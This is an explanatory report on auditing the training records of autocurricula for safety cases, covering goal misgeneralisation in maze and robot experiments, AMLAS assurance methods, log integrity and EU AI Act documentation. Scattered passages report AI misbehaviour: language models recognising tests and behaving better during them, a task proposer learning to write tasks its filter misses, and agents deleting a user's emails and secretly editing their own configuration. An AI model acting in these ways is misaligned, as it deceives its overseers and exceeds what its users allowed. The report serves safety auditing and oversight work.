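The first theorem shows that a bad policy is possible, but not that training will produce it. The second assumes that training gets close to the minimum, that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels, and that the student sees the whole maze. If the student sees only part of it, some regret may be unavoidable, which can weaken the guarantee.

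### How common do distinguishing levels have to be?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theorems in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. The mouse is rewarded only for opening chests, but most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a student that hoards keys does well. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the same student wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

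The researchers varied the generator's share of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1 and included 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained students with domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL, for 200 million steps in the cheese worlds and 400 million in the third environment. They then tested each student on 256 distinguishing levels.

With domain randomisation, agents pursued the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in the corner and keys worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. These agents did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly by the proxy goal on the test levels, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn.

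These thresholds correspond to many training levels. Each batch of 256 levels takes 32,768 steps, so a run of 200 million steps uses about 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, the student in the corner world trained on about 16,000 mazes with separately placed cheese and still learned to go to the corner. An auditor who found thousands of such mazes in a log might have expected the student to learn to go to the cheese.

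Regret-based selection usually raised the share of distinguishing levels above the generator's, which prevented the failure at lower starting shares. In the corner world, every regret-based method tested succeeded when the generator's share was 1%. The most robust combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return, prevented the failure in all three worlds at every share above zero, but that calculation isn't available for most real tasks.

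In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When edits could move the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even if the generator produced no distinguishing levels. Distinguishing levels can therefore make up a large share of training even when the generator produces none.

### When regret estimates hide the useful levels

The keys world was an exception. Without the exact calculation, the algorithm used an estimate similar to MaxMC, which is the student's best return so far on a level minus its current average. With that estimate, selection did not raise the share of distinguishing levels as it did elsewhere, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

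The likely cause is that the best return so far is a poor estimate of the best possible return when chests are rare. Suppose a student averages 0.9 chests on a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, and has never opened more than one there. Ignoring discounting, the estimated regret is 0.1, but the true regret is 2.1. On a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, it averages 2.5 chests and has opened 3, so the estimated and true regret are both 0.5. The algorithm therefore favours the second level, where the student has much less to learn. The problem is related to the earlier finding that common regret estimates correlate with success rate. ACCEL may suffer more than PLR because it also makes edited copies of the levels it wrongly favours.

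A developer who relied on the second theorem would miss this failure, but counting the distinguishing levels in the record would reveal it.

### One log has a different share for each proxy

For an audit, the important number in these experiments is the share of distinguishing levels. The total number of mazes, their average difficulty and their variety could all look acceptable even if the cheese was in the corner in 99% of them.

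Someone who already suspects the right proxy can easily compute the share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked whether the cheese was outside the corner, whether the cheese and dish were apart, or how many keys and chests there were. These checks are approximate. In about 7% of the mazes from the corner world's distinguishing generator, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so the maze passes the check but gives the student no reason to prefer the cheese.

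Someone must suspect a particular proxy before they can count the training tasks that distinguish it from the intended goal. The share of such tasks can also differ between proxies, even in the same log. Suppose 10% of the training mazes have cheese outside the corner, but the cheese is always yellow and nothing else is. The share is then 10% for the proxy "go to the corner" and zero for "go to anything yellow". Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which training did not distinguish color from shape. The agents trained on mazes with a yellow diamond, and the designers wanted them to learn its shape. When the agents later had to choose between a red diamond and a yellow line, they tended to choose the line.

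Finding no hazardous levels in a random sample of the log is reassuring, but finding no distinguishing levels for a plausible proxy is a concern. If 3,000 random records contain none, such levels probably make up less than 0.1% of the log, far less than the 1% to 10% that domain randomisation needed.

An auditor can look for proxies by listing features that usually accompany the reward, such as the goal's position, colour and distance from the start. For each feature, the auditor counts the training levels in which following it would have led the agent away from the goal. The features with the lowest counts are the most worrying. This search can miss features that nobody thought to list.

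Inspecting the agent itself can also suggest proxies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a small, readable decision tree. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task, and it then got stuck in test levels where the goal or lava had moved. Getting stuck is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than running to an empty corner, because an agent that had memorized a route would also get stuck. Most agents are large neural networks, which are much harder to read.

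### The same training levels, different goals

Even with the right proxy, the share of distinguishing levels doesn't determine what the agent learns. In the dish world, the student received the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six to make the dish more noticeable. When they used only one, all the methods became fairly robust, even when the share was low. Domain randomisation draws from the same mazes in both set-ups, so an auditor could not have told them apart from a list of levels without also knowing how the program presented each maze to the student.

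An agent's behaviour also depends on which features its network learns most readily. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, then tested them in mazes with two other objects. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Colour and shape went together in every training maze, so the share of distinguishing levels was zero for both features. The type of image-processing network they used learned some features more readily than others, and the cross was the strongest.

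Brown and Young then tried to predict such preferences from training history alone. Their model gives each object a value based on its features, and simulates training by raising the value of the goal object. Some features gain value faster than others, and training on one can also change the value of another. If a maze contains objects a and b with values v(a) and v(b), the predicted chance that the agent goes to a is

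P(a) = exp(v(a)) / (exp(v(a)) + exp(v(b)) + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object. The researchers fitted 57 numbers, shared by all 298 agents, and compared the model's predictions with the agents' choices between 276 pairs of objects. The table shows how often the model correctly predicted which object was more popular, excluding near-ties.

| Information about training | Correct predictions |
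|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 87.7% |
| All stages, ignoring order | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 77.3% |

A record of only the last training stage predicts behavior clearly less well than a record of every stage, which supports keeping the early part of a log. Ignoring the order of the stages made predictions only very slightly worse on average, although swapping two stages whose goals shared a feature could change an agent's preferences significantly. These agents had at most two stages of training, so the result may not hold for an autocurriculum that changes thousands of times.

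The researchers calculated these percentages on the same agents they had used to fit the model. Predictions for held-out training histories were almost as good. But each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same network design in small mazes. The researchers also had to test many agents before they could predict how others would behave. A training history therefore predicts much more when combined with test results from similar agents.

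For language models, the starting weights add another unknown. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended on the quality of each action, and a separate trait was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. Under the same reward function, the trait became more common when its correlation with quality was positive and less common when it was negative. The change also depended on how common the trait was at the start. An auditor with only the tasks and the reward function could not have predicted the change, but one with the episodes could have measured the correlation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for describing such training pressures.

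### Equal scores, unequal transfer

An agent can also pursue the right goal and fail because it lacks the skill. Gilewicz and colleagues' robot benchmark tests how well skill transfers. It pairs each of 14 curricula with each of five robots and runs each pairing five times, for 350 runs in total. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps.

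The researchers tested every robot on 2,048 random terrains from this family at a quarter of full difficulty. They also built a test set of seven kinds of terrain that no curriculum included, such as regular staircases, trenches and waves. A robot succeeds if it travels a set distance without falling. The table shows average success rates for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour.

| Robot | Curriculum | Random terrain | Held-out terrain |
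|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | Domain randomisation, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Go1 | Domain randomisation, easy terrain only | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| Go1 | Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Barkour | ACCEL scored by learning progress | 59.0% | 30.1% |
| Barkour | Terrain curriculum | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Barkour | Replay scored by learnability | 31.1% | 45.2% |

The terrain curriculum makes a terrain harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed. On Go1, this curriculum and training only on easy terrain performed about equally on random terrain, but the curriculum did 7.2 percentage points better on held-out terrain. On Barkour, two curricula that were nearly equal on random terrain differed by 12.7 points on held-out terrain. Replay scored by learnability had the best held-out result on Barkour, but it solved only about half as many random terrains as the method that solved the most.

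The random test doesn't exactly match training. The easy curriculum trained at a tenth of full difficulty, while the terrain curriculum could reach full difficulty, so someone who knew both training distributions might have guessed that the terrain curriculum would transfer better. But the same reasoning would also favour full-range domain randomisation, which included plenty of hard terrain and had the worst result of the three on Go1's held-out set.

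Training on the same terrain distribution used in the test didn't guarantee good performance either. Full-range domain randomisation trains on random terrain at full difficulty, but when tested on that terrain it was not in the leading group for any robot. On Go1, the terrain curriculum did best, with 19.1%. This is plausibly because robots that mostly fall learn little from the terrain.

Results also varied between runs with the same training distribution. On the Go2 robot, students trained with full-range domain randomisation averaged a 51.2% success rate on flat ground, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across five seeds. Gilewicz and colleagues attribute the large spread on this robot to runs in which the robot never learned to walk.

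### What to predict and what to test

A complete record that includes outcomes is most useful for predicting how the student will behave on levels like those it played late in training. If the mouse reached the cheese in 480 of the last 500 training mazes where the cheese was outside the corner, the final student is probably not just heading for the corner. That success rate is better evidence than the share of such mazes in training because it describes what the student did.

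The average result can also limit how bad the student's behaviour is on distinguishing levels. Regret is never negative, so

average regret on distinguishing levels ≤ average regret on all levels / α

Suppose the final student's average regret on the training distribution is 0.02. If 10% of the training levels are distinguishing, its average regret on them is at most 0.2. If only 1% are, the limit is 2, which is useless when returns can't exceed 1. The calculation needs true regret, so it works for mazes that a program can solve but not for tasks where the best return is unknown.

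If the share is zero, the record instead supports the conclusion that the reward did not favor the true goal over that proxy. Which goal the student learns then depends on the network, how the program presents the level, and chance, so only testing the student can show which one it learned.

An auditor who knows the proxy and has the simulator can run that test directly by moving the cheese and watching the mouse. If the mouse reaches the cheese in all of 256 randomly chosen solvable test mazes, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on its failure rate in such mazes. Computing the share requires the same knowledge of the proxy and gives weaker evidence about the agent. The share is more useful for explaining a failure or deciding which of many possible proxies to test first.

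Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested individual students on one wall layout with the cheese in each of 122 positions, and found positions where some students did badly. An average over random mazes can hide these failures, so the auditor should also report results by cheese position. The test should include new layouts and larger mazes if the agent will meet them in use, because the robot results show that success on one family of levels can be a poor guide to success on another.

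## Can the records support a safety case when nobody chose the tasks?

Before a robot starts work among people, someone usually has to argue that it is safe enough. Engineers in many industries write this argument down as a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The main claim might be that a delivery vehicle is safe in a certain warehouse. Narrower claims support it, such as that the vehicle rarely hits obstacles, and test results or other evidence support those claims.

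AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that deals with a machine-learned component. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. In the data stage, the team writes requirements for the data, collects three separate datasets and checks whether they meet the requirements. Developers train the model on the first dataset and run their own tests on the second. In the verification stage, testers use the third, which the developers don't get to see, to look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

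The data requirements cover four properties:

- Relevance is how closely the data match the setting of use. A diagnostic model for UK hospitals should learn from images taken by the types of X-ray machine those hospitals have.
- Completeness is how much of the range of conditions the data cover. For a system that reads 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of occlusion, there are 16,856 combinations to check. The team might find that it has no pictures of a half-covered 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.
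- Balance is how the examples are spread over those conditions. In the training data for a DeepMind model that detects acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male.
- Accuracy is whether the data, including their labels, are correct. One model for retinal images made 30% fewer errors after the three specialists who supplied the labels settled their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

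Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone can't guarantee a model that meets its safety requirements. The data only have to make such a model possible, and verification provides the direct evidence of safety. The same limit applies to anything an auditor learns from the records of an autocurriculum.

### A training plan in place of a dataset

AMLAS deals mainly with models that learn from fixed, labelled data. In reinforcement learning there is no dataset to inspect in advance, because the agent's own actions produce the data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts the method into AMLAS-RL, which replaces AMLAS's three datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The training plan describes the simulator, how episodes start and end, and what the team will record.

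Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal in a space with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. In at least 60% of missions, the vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out. It must also spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones and collide in at most 10% of missions. Under the training plan, every object starts each episode in a uniformly random free position, and the team first trains the vehicle for 500 episodes. The table shows how the vehicle performed after training.

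| Test | Trials | Reached the goal in time | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' tests, random positions | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random positions | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starting near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

In the general tests, the vehicle met all three requirements. When the verification team started it between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it missed two, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising the plans.

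The time in unsafe zones is more convincing evidence of failure than the success rate. With 250 trials, the success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so 57.6% doesn't show that the true rate is below 60%. The 60.8% from 500 trials doesn't show that it is above 60% either. The general result for unsafe zones may also overstate safety, because the requirement limits every mission and the table gives averages. An average of 15.51 timesteps could include many missions of more than 20.

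Because the plan fixes the placement, anyone can work out before training how often the vehicle will start close to the obstacle. In an arena 4 metres by 4 metres, for example, the ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle covers about 1% of the floor, so about five of the 500 training episodes would start there. A reviewer could object that five is too few, and the team could change the plan before training starts.

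Under an autocurriculum, the share might be 1% at the start and 30% a week later, and nobody can calculate it beforehand, so a plan could only describe the generator and the selection rule. Even with random placement, the plan doesn't fully determine what the vehicle experiences, because the reward affects where it drives. Imrie and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Records for the four properties

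For an autocurriculum, the record of the run has to provide the information that a dataset or plan would otherwise provide. Which fields the record needs depends on the property being checked.

| Property | Question about the generated tasks | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Do the tasks resemble the setting of use? | Task content, starting states and simulator version, to compare with measurements from the real setting |
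| Completeness | Did the student train on every kind of situation it will meet? | All tasks that updated the student, sorted into kinds |
| Balance | How much training did each kind get, and when? | Time and number of steps for each use of a task |
| Accuracy | Did the simulator behave realistically, and did the reward match what the designers wanted? | Reward code, final rewards, and episodes to check them against |

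A level archive from the end of the run can't show whether the training data was complete, because some levels are missing from it. It also can't show whether the data was balanced, because it doesn't record how many times each level was replayed.

Balance needs a different standard when a curriculum chooses the tasks, because a curriculum skews training on purpose. AMLAS allows an imbalance if the team justifies it. If the skew is in features the agent can see, the team could argue that the agent needed the extra practice. For features it can't see, such as black ice, the team should show that the skew didn't teach the agent to misjudge how likely they are.

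Accuracy is the hardest property to establish when language models write their own problems. The log of an R-Zero run can show which answer earned the reward, but not whether it was right.

Suppose a company trains the delivery vehicle with robust PLR and keeps every field in the table. It could use the record in a safety case in four ways.

### Arguing that the training covered enough

The company might argue that the vehicle has practised everything it will meet. The company would then have to show that its list of situations is complete and that the vehicle trained enough on each one. It would also have to assume that enough training on a situation makes the vehicle safe in it.

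A complete list gets long quickly, because every new feature multiplies the number of combinations. If training drew 100,000 levels evenly from 16,856 kinds, about 45 kinds would still be missing by chance. With PLR, the gaps are systematic, because it tends to discard levels that the vehicle always fails. The kinds missing late in training may therefore include the situations that the vehicle handles worst.

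Nobody knows how much training is enough, either. The mouse still learned to run to the corner after training on thousands of mazes where the cheese was somewhere else.

Heavy training on one kind of task can even be a sign that the agent is bad at it. Suppose that starts near the obstacle took up 30% of the vehicle's training because it kept failing about half of them, while starts on open floor took up 2% because it mastered them immediately. A reviewer who treated more training as evidence of safety would wrongly conclude that the vehicle is safer near the obstacle than on open floor.

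A better claim would use outcomes from late in the run, for instance that the vehicle reached the goal in 60% of its last 2,000 episodes near the obstacle. This figure can still mislead, because it may differ from the success rate on random starts. It may be lower because PLR chooses levels that the vehicle finds hard, or higher if the vehicle has played the same few levels so often that it has memorised them. The company would have to test the vehicle on new levels to find out how well it performs on them.

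A coverage count is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If the warehouse has ramps and the record contains no tasks with ramps, the company has no basis for claiming that training prepared the vehicle for them.

### Arguing that no task was hazardous

Alternatively, the company might argue that the vehicle can't have learned anything dangerous because none of its tasks taught dangerous behaviour. For this argument, a "hazardous" level has to be one that rewards behaviour nobody wants, such as pushing through a barrier because that is the shortest route. Containing danger isn't enough to make a level hazardous, since the vehicle needs practice near obstacles.

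This argument works only if reviewers can recognise such a level and have checked enough of the log, since a random sample can miss rare ones. Its weakest part is the assumption that dangerous behaviour comes only from dangerous tasks.

Training levels can all look harmless even when the agent learns something dangerous. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that might learn to drive everywhere in reverse because the reward doesn't discourage it. Reversing could be dangerous depending on how the vehicle carries its load. A fault in the reward code can teach dangerous behaviour that the levels don't reveal. A language model may also know harmful things from its earlier training that no task in the curriculum covers.

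If reviewers do find a hazardous level, they may not be able to tell what effect it had. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as a traceability problem in open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing things an observer finds new but can learn to predict. Its examples include systems like POET, in which agents and environments develop together. A small early change in such a system can cascade. If the company trained a second vehicle without the suspect level, that vehicle would perform differently in the next round and so get different levels afterward. Any difference between the two vehicles could come from those later levels.

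A complete log would let the company partly work around this problem. It could switch off the selection rule and train new vehicles on the recorded sequence of levels, half with the suspect level and half without it, so that the rest of the curriculum stays the same. Because training also varies by chance, each group would need several vehicles, which is practical for a small simulated robot but hardly for a large language model.

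A complete search of the log can rule out a specific explanation. If the vehicle pushes through a barrier in a test and no level in the log contained a barrier, the company can stop looking for a faulty barrier level and examine the reward for short routes instead.

### Arguing from the limits of the generator

The company could also try to show that the generator could not produce a certain kind of hazardous level. If the generator can place only a goal, an obstacle and unsafe zones on a flat floor, no level rewarded the vehicle for hitting a person. This holds for every level in the run, including levels whose records are lost, and for every future run with the same code. The other arguments cover fewer levels or need more data.

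The auditor has to read the code that actually ran, including any step that edits levels. In one of the maze experiments, the generator never put the cheese outside the corner, but ACCEL's edits did. The hazard also has to be something the code can exclude. An auditor can easily check a list of objects to confirm that no level contains people, but whether a reckless route ever earns the most reward depends on how the objects, the physics and the reward function combine.

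When a language model writes the tasks, it can produce almost anything, so a filter has to provide the limit, and the argument depends on the filter's error rate. Suppose a model proposes a million tasks, 0.1% of them are hazardous, and the filter catches 99% of those. Ten hazardous tasks get through. If the curriculum replays each of them 100 times, they account for 1,000 episodes. A proposer rewarded for accepted tasks might also learn to write the kinds that the filter misses.

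Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting what such systems can explore, by keeping them close to behaviour known to be safe or by capping how much complexity each new item can add. These limits make it easier to argue that the system could not have generated hazardous tasks, but harder to argue that training covered enough. For example, if the generator can't place a person in a level, the vehicle won't learn to stop for people.

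The company would then have to keep people out of the warehouse or protect them another way, such as with a separate emergency brake that doesn't use machine learning. AMLAS allows for such a backup, which can reduce what the company has to prove about the learned component in its safety case.

### Using the record to choose the tests

The company can also use the record only to decide what to test, and base the safety case on how the finished vehicle behaves. For this, it needs a record good enough to identify the situations in which the vehicle might be weak, a way to recreate them, and some reason to think that the vehicle behaves in tests as it would in use.

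The AMLAS-RL example shows why the choice of tests matters. If 1% of random positions are close to the obstacle, 500 random trials contain about five of them. Even if the vehicle failed all five, its overall success rate would fall by only one percentage point. The verification team found the problem because it chose that situation and tested it 250 times.

With an autocurriculum, a tester could use the log to choose such tests, looking for situations that the vehicle was still failing late in training or had not practised for a long time. If the company could run 1,000 trials, it might use 400 for random positions and 60 for each of the ten most doubtful situations. If the vehicle got through all 60 trials of one situation without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate there would be 5%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 300 trials without a collision.

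A mistake in the record does less damage here than in the other arguments. If the company wrongly concludes from the log that the vehicle is weak on ramps, it wastes some trials but doesn't make a false safety claim. The greater danger is a kind of weakness that has no label in the log and that the testers have no name for, so some trials should stay random.

The tests also have to stay separate from training. If the program adds failed tests to the level archive, the vehicle will practise on them, and passing them later will be weaker evidence of safety. The verification team can tell the developers that the vehicle struggles near obstacles without handing over the exact positions.

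Another difficulty is that language models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company assesses the danger from its own models, lists this among its limitations. Comparing a model's behaviour in training episodes with its behaviour in tests might help an auditor a little, although the model could also recognise training.

### Requirements written after the run

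In AMLAS, the team decides what data it needs and then collects them. A sceptic could object that, with an autocurriculum, the company could wait for the run to finish, look through the record and write requirements that the run happens to meet. If it tried 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one looked good.

The company can avoid this by writing requirements for the record before training starts, such as at least 2,000 episodes near the obstacle in the last tenth of the run. The program can count these episodes and, if there are too few, add levels of that kind until the requirement is met, which means that someone has chosen part of the training. Anchor-and-Harvest already reserves a set share of each session for the ordinary game, and naive grounding fixes the rate of ice while the curriculum determines everything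 else. However, the added levels replace others from which the vehicle might have learned more.

AMLAS requires a report that justifies the data requirements, so the report should also explain why the written minimum is 2,000 episodes and not 200. The best justification here would be earlier runs in which vehicles with fewer episodes failed the tests.

Revising the requirements later can be legitimate. Under AMLAS, teams are expected to return to earlier stages when verification fails. But after a revision the company needs new tests, because it has already seen how the vehicle performed on the old ones.

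### Who wrote the record?

Another objection is that the record comes from the system under audit. This is a more serious problem for some fields in the record than for others. Ordinary software counts the steps in an episode, and although a bug could make the count wrong, training doesn't reward the software for miscounting. But training does change what a task-writing language model writes, so if the model labels a task "sorting practice", the label is weak evidence of what the task involves. In OMNI-EPIC, even the code that decides whether a robot succeeded often disagreed with human judgments.

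An auditor should therefore classify tasks by their content, not their labels, and run the reward code instead of reading its description. The company should store the log where the agent can't write to it, and test that writes are actually blocked, because the sandbox in one of Avalon's environments had never been switched on.

The company might also want to alter the log later to make it look better. To guard against that, it can compute a short digital fingerprint of the log every hour and deposit it with an outsider. Any later change to the log would give a different fingerprint. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the entries were true when the program wrote them, so an auditor would also need to recheck some. If 1% of the entries are false, rechecking 300 random ones gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, provided that the recheck is reliable. Rechecking many of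 the entries requires a model checkpoint from the point in the run when they were written.

### Training that continues after the audit

Even a sound safety case can go out of date. Sheth and colleagues express this by estimating, at time t, the expected harm R from an output A that the system will produce later. With ε as the highest acceptable risk, certification fails if, for some times t < t′ < t*,

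R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

In words, what the system produces at t′ is safe enough, but something it produces later, at t*, isn't. They conclude that testing an open-ended system once isn't sufficient and that evaluation has to continue for as long as the system changes.

The simplest option for the delivery vehicle is to stop training and certify that version. Its policy then stays the same, although the warehouse may change. If the company wants to keep training, it can certify each new version separately and specify in advance what would make the safety case lapse. For example, any update to the vehicle's weights might require repeating the standard tests, and any new kind of level that makes up more than 1% of training might require new tests.

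Those repeat tests need enough trials to detect a decline. With 250 trials, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the company could easily miss a fall from 64% to 60%. About 2,400 trials would reduce the standard error to one point, which is cheap in a simulator but expensive with real vehicles.

An agent that keeps notes or can change its own instructions can start behaving differently even if its weights are frozen. Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents, neither of which required further training, with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In one, the software condensed a long session to save space and lost the instruction to ask before acting, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. In the other, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody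 noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. A safety case for such an agent has to cover its memory and settings as well as its weights, and a curriculum log doesn't include the agent's memory or settings.

### Varied training as a source of safety

Fixed plans are easier to document, but a company should not avoid autocurricula for that reason, because an automatic search can find tasks that people would not think of. The vehicle that failed near the obstacle had trained under a plan that people wrote. They chose uniform placement, which seems fair but rarely produces that situation. A curriculum that selects levels on which the vehicle sometimes fails might well have found these starts and trained the vehicle on them.

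Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended methods can generate varied and hostile examples that make a model more robust, and can help find weaknesses in a finished model. They argue that safety analysis is still needed, because the process that finds useful tasks can also lead to failures that are harder to predict once the system operates outside the conditions in which it was tested.

Experimental results so far are mixed. Regret-based selection made robots drive better on unfamiliar race tracks and often kept the mouse from learning to run to the corner. But on one of the four-legged robots, a version of ACCEL did much worse on held-out terrain than a simple curriculum that raised the difficulty step by step. A company therefore can't assume that an autocurriculum has made its vehicle robust, but it can test whether it has and use the results as evidence in the safety case.

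### What EU law requires

European Union law will require some of this record-keeping. Under the AI Act, companies will have to prepare technical documentation for a high-risk AI system before they put it on the market, and keep it up to date, according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

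According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the documentation must describe, where relevant, the training methods and the training data, including the data's origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the company obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. The page's list of requirements doesn't mention tasks that a program generates during training.

A company could explain how it selected its levels by describing PLR's rule. The data's scope and main characteristics would be harder to describe without a record, because they depend on the run. But the annex requires only a general description of the data, not a list of every task or the amount of training on each, so a few plots and counts might be enough. The annex is stricter about testing, requiring logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

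According to the law firm CMS, a related duty in Article 10 requires companies to use training, validation and testing data sets that meet set criteria when they develop high-risk systems that learn from data. This wording suits a fixed collection of examples better than a stream of levels that depends on the student, and it isn't obvious how regulators will apply it to an autocurriculum.

If the vehicle keeps learning after it is sold, the annex also requires the company to describe in detail any changes it has determined in advance, including changes in performance, and how the system will continue to comply with the law. The company can describe the rule by which the vehicle will change, but it can't predict which levels the rule will select or how well the vehicle will perform afterwards. It would probably have to set limits on performance and explain how it will enforce them.

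A company that trains a vehicle today and sells it in 2028 will have to write this documentation long after the training run has finished. If it didn't keep records during the run, it may have little to put under "main characteristics".

### What a current safety argument rests on

Developers of the most capable language models already publish arguments that resemble safety cases. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Three of the argument's eight main claims are that the models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that hidden and severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

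Anthropic uses evidence about training to support one claim, the one about hidden misalignment, alongside experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, and tests of the current models. It calls such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on how it trained the models and "unlikely" based on its tests, so it appears to give knowledge of the training process less weight than direct tests.

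METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

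The equivalent argument for the delivery vehicle would be that it is too light and slow to hurt anyone, however badly it drives. This can be a good argument, and it requires no training records. But it stops working when the company builds a heavier and faster vehicle. As language models become more capable, a safety case will have to depend more on evidence about how they behave and what training rewarded.

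The review also shows how much individual records can matter. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal report, which included those examples, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's report can judge whether its argument follows from the evidence presented. To check whether that evidence is representative, they would need to draw their own sample from the training and monitoring records.
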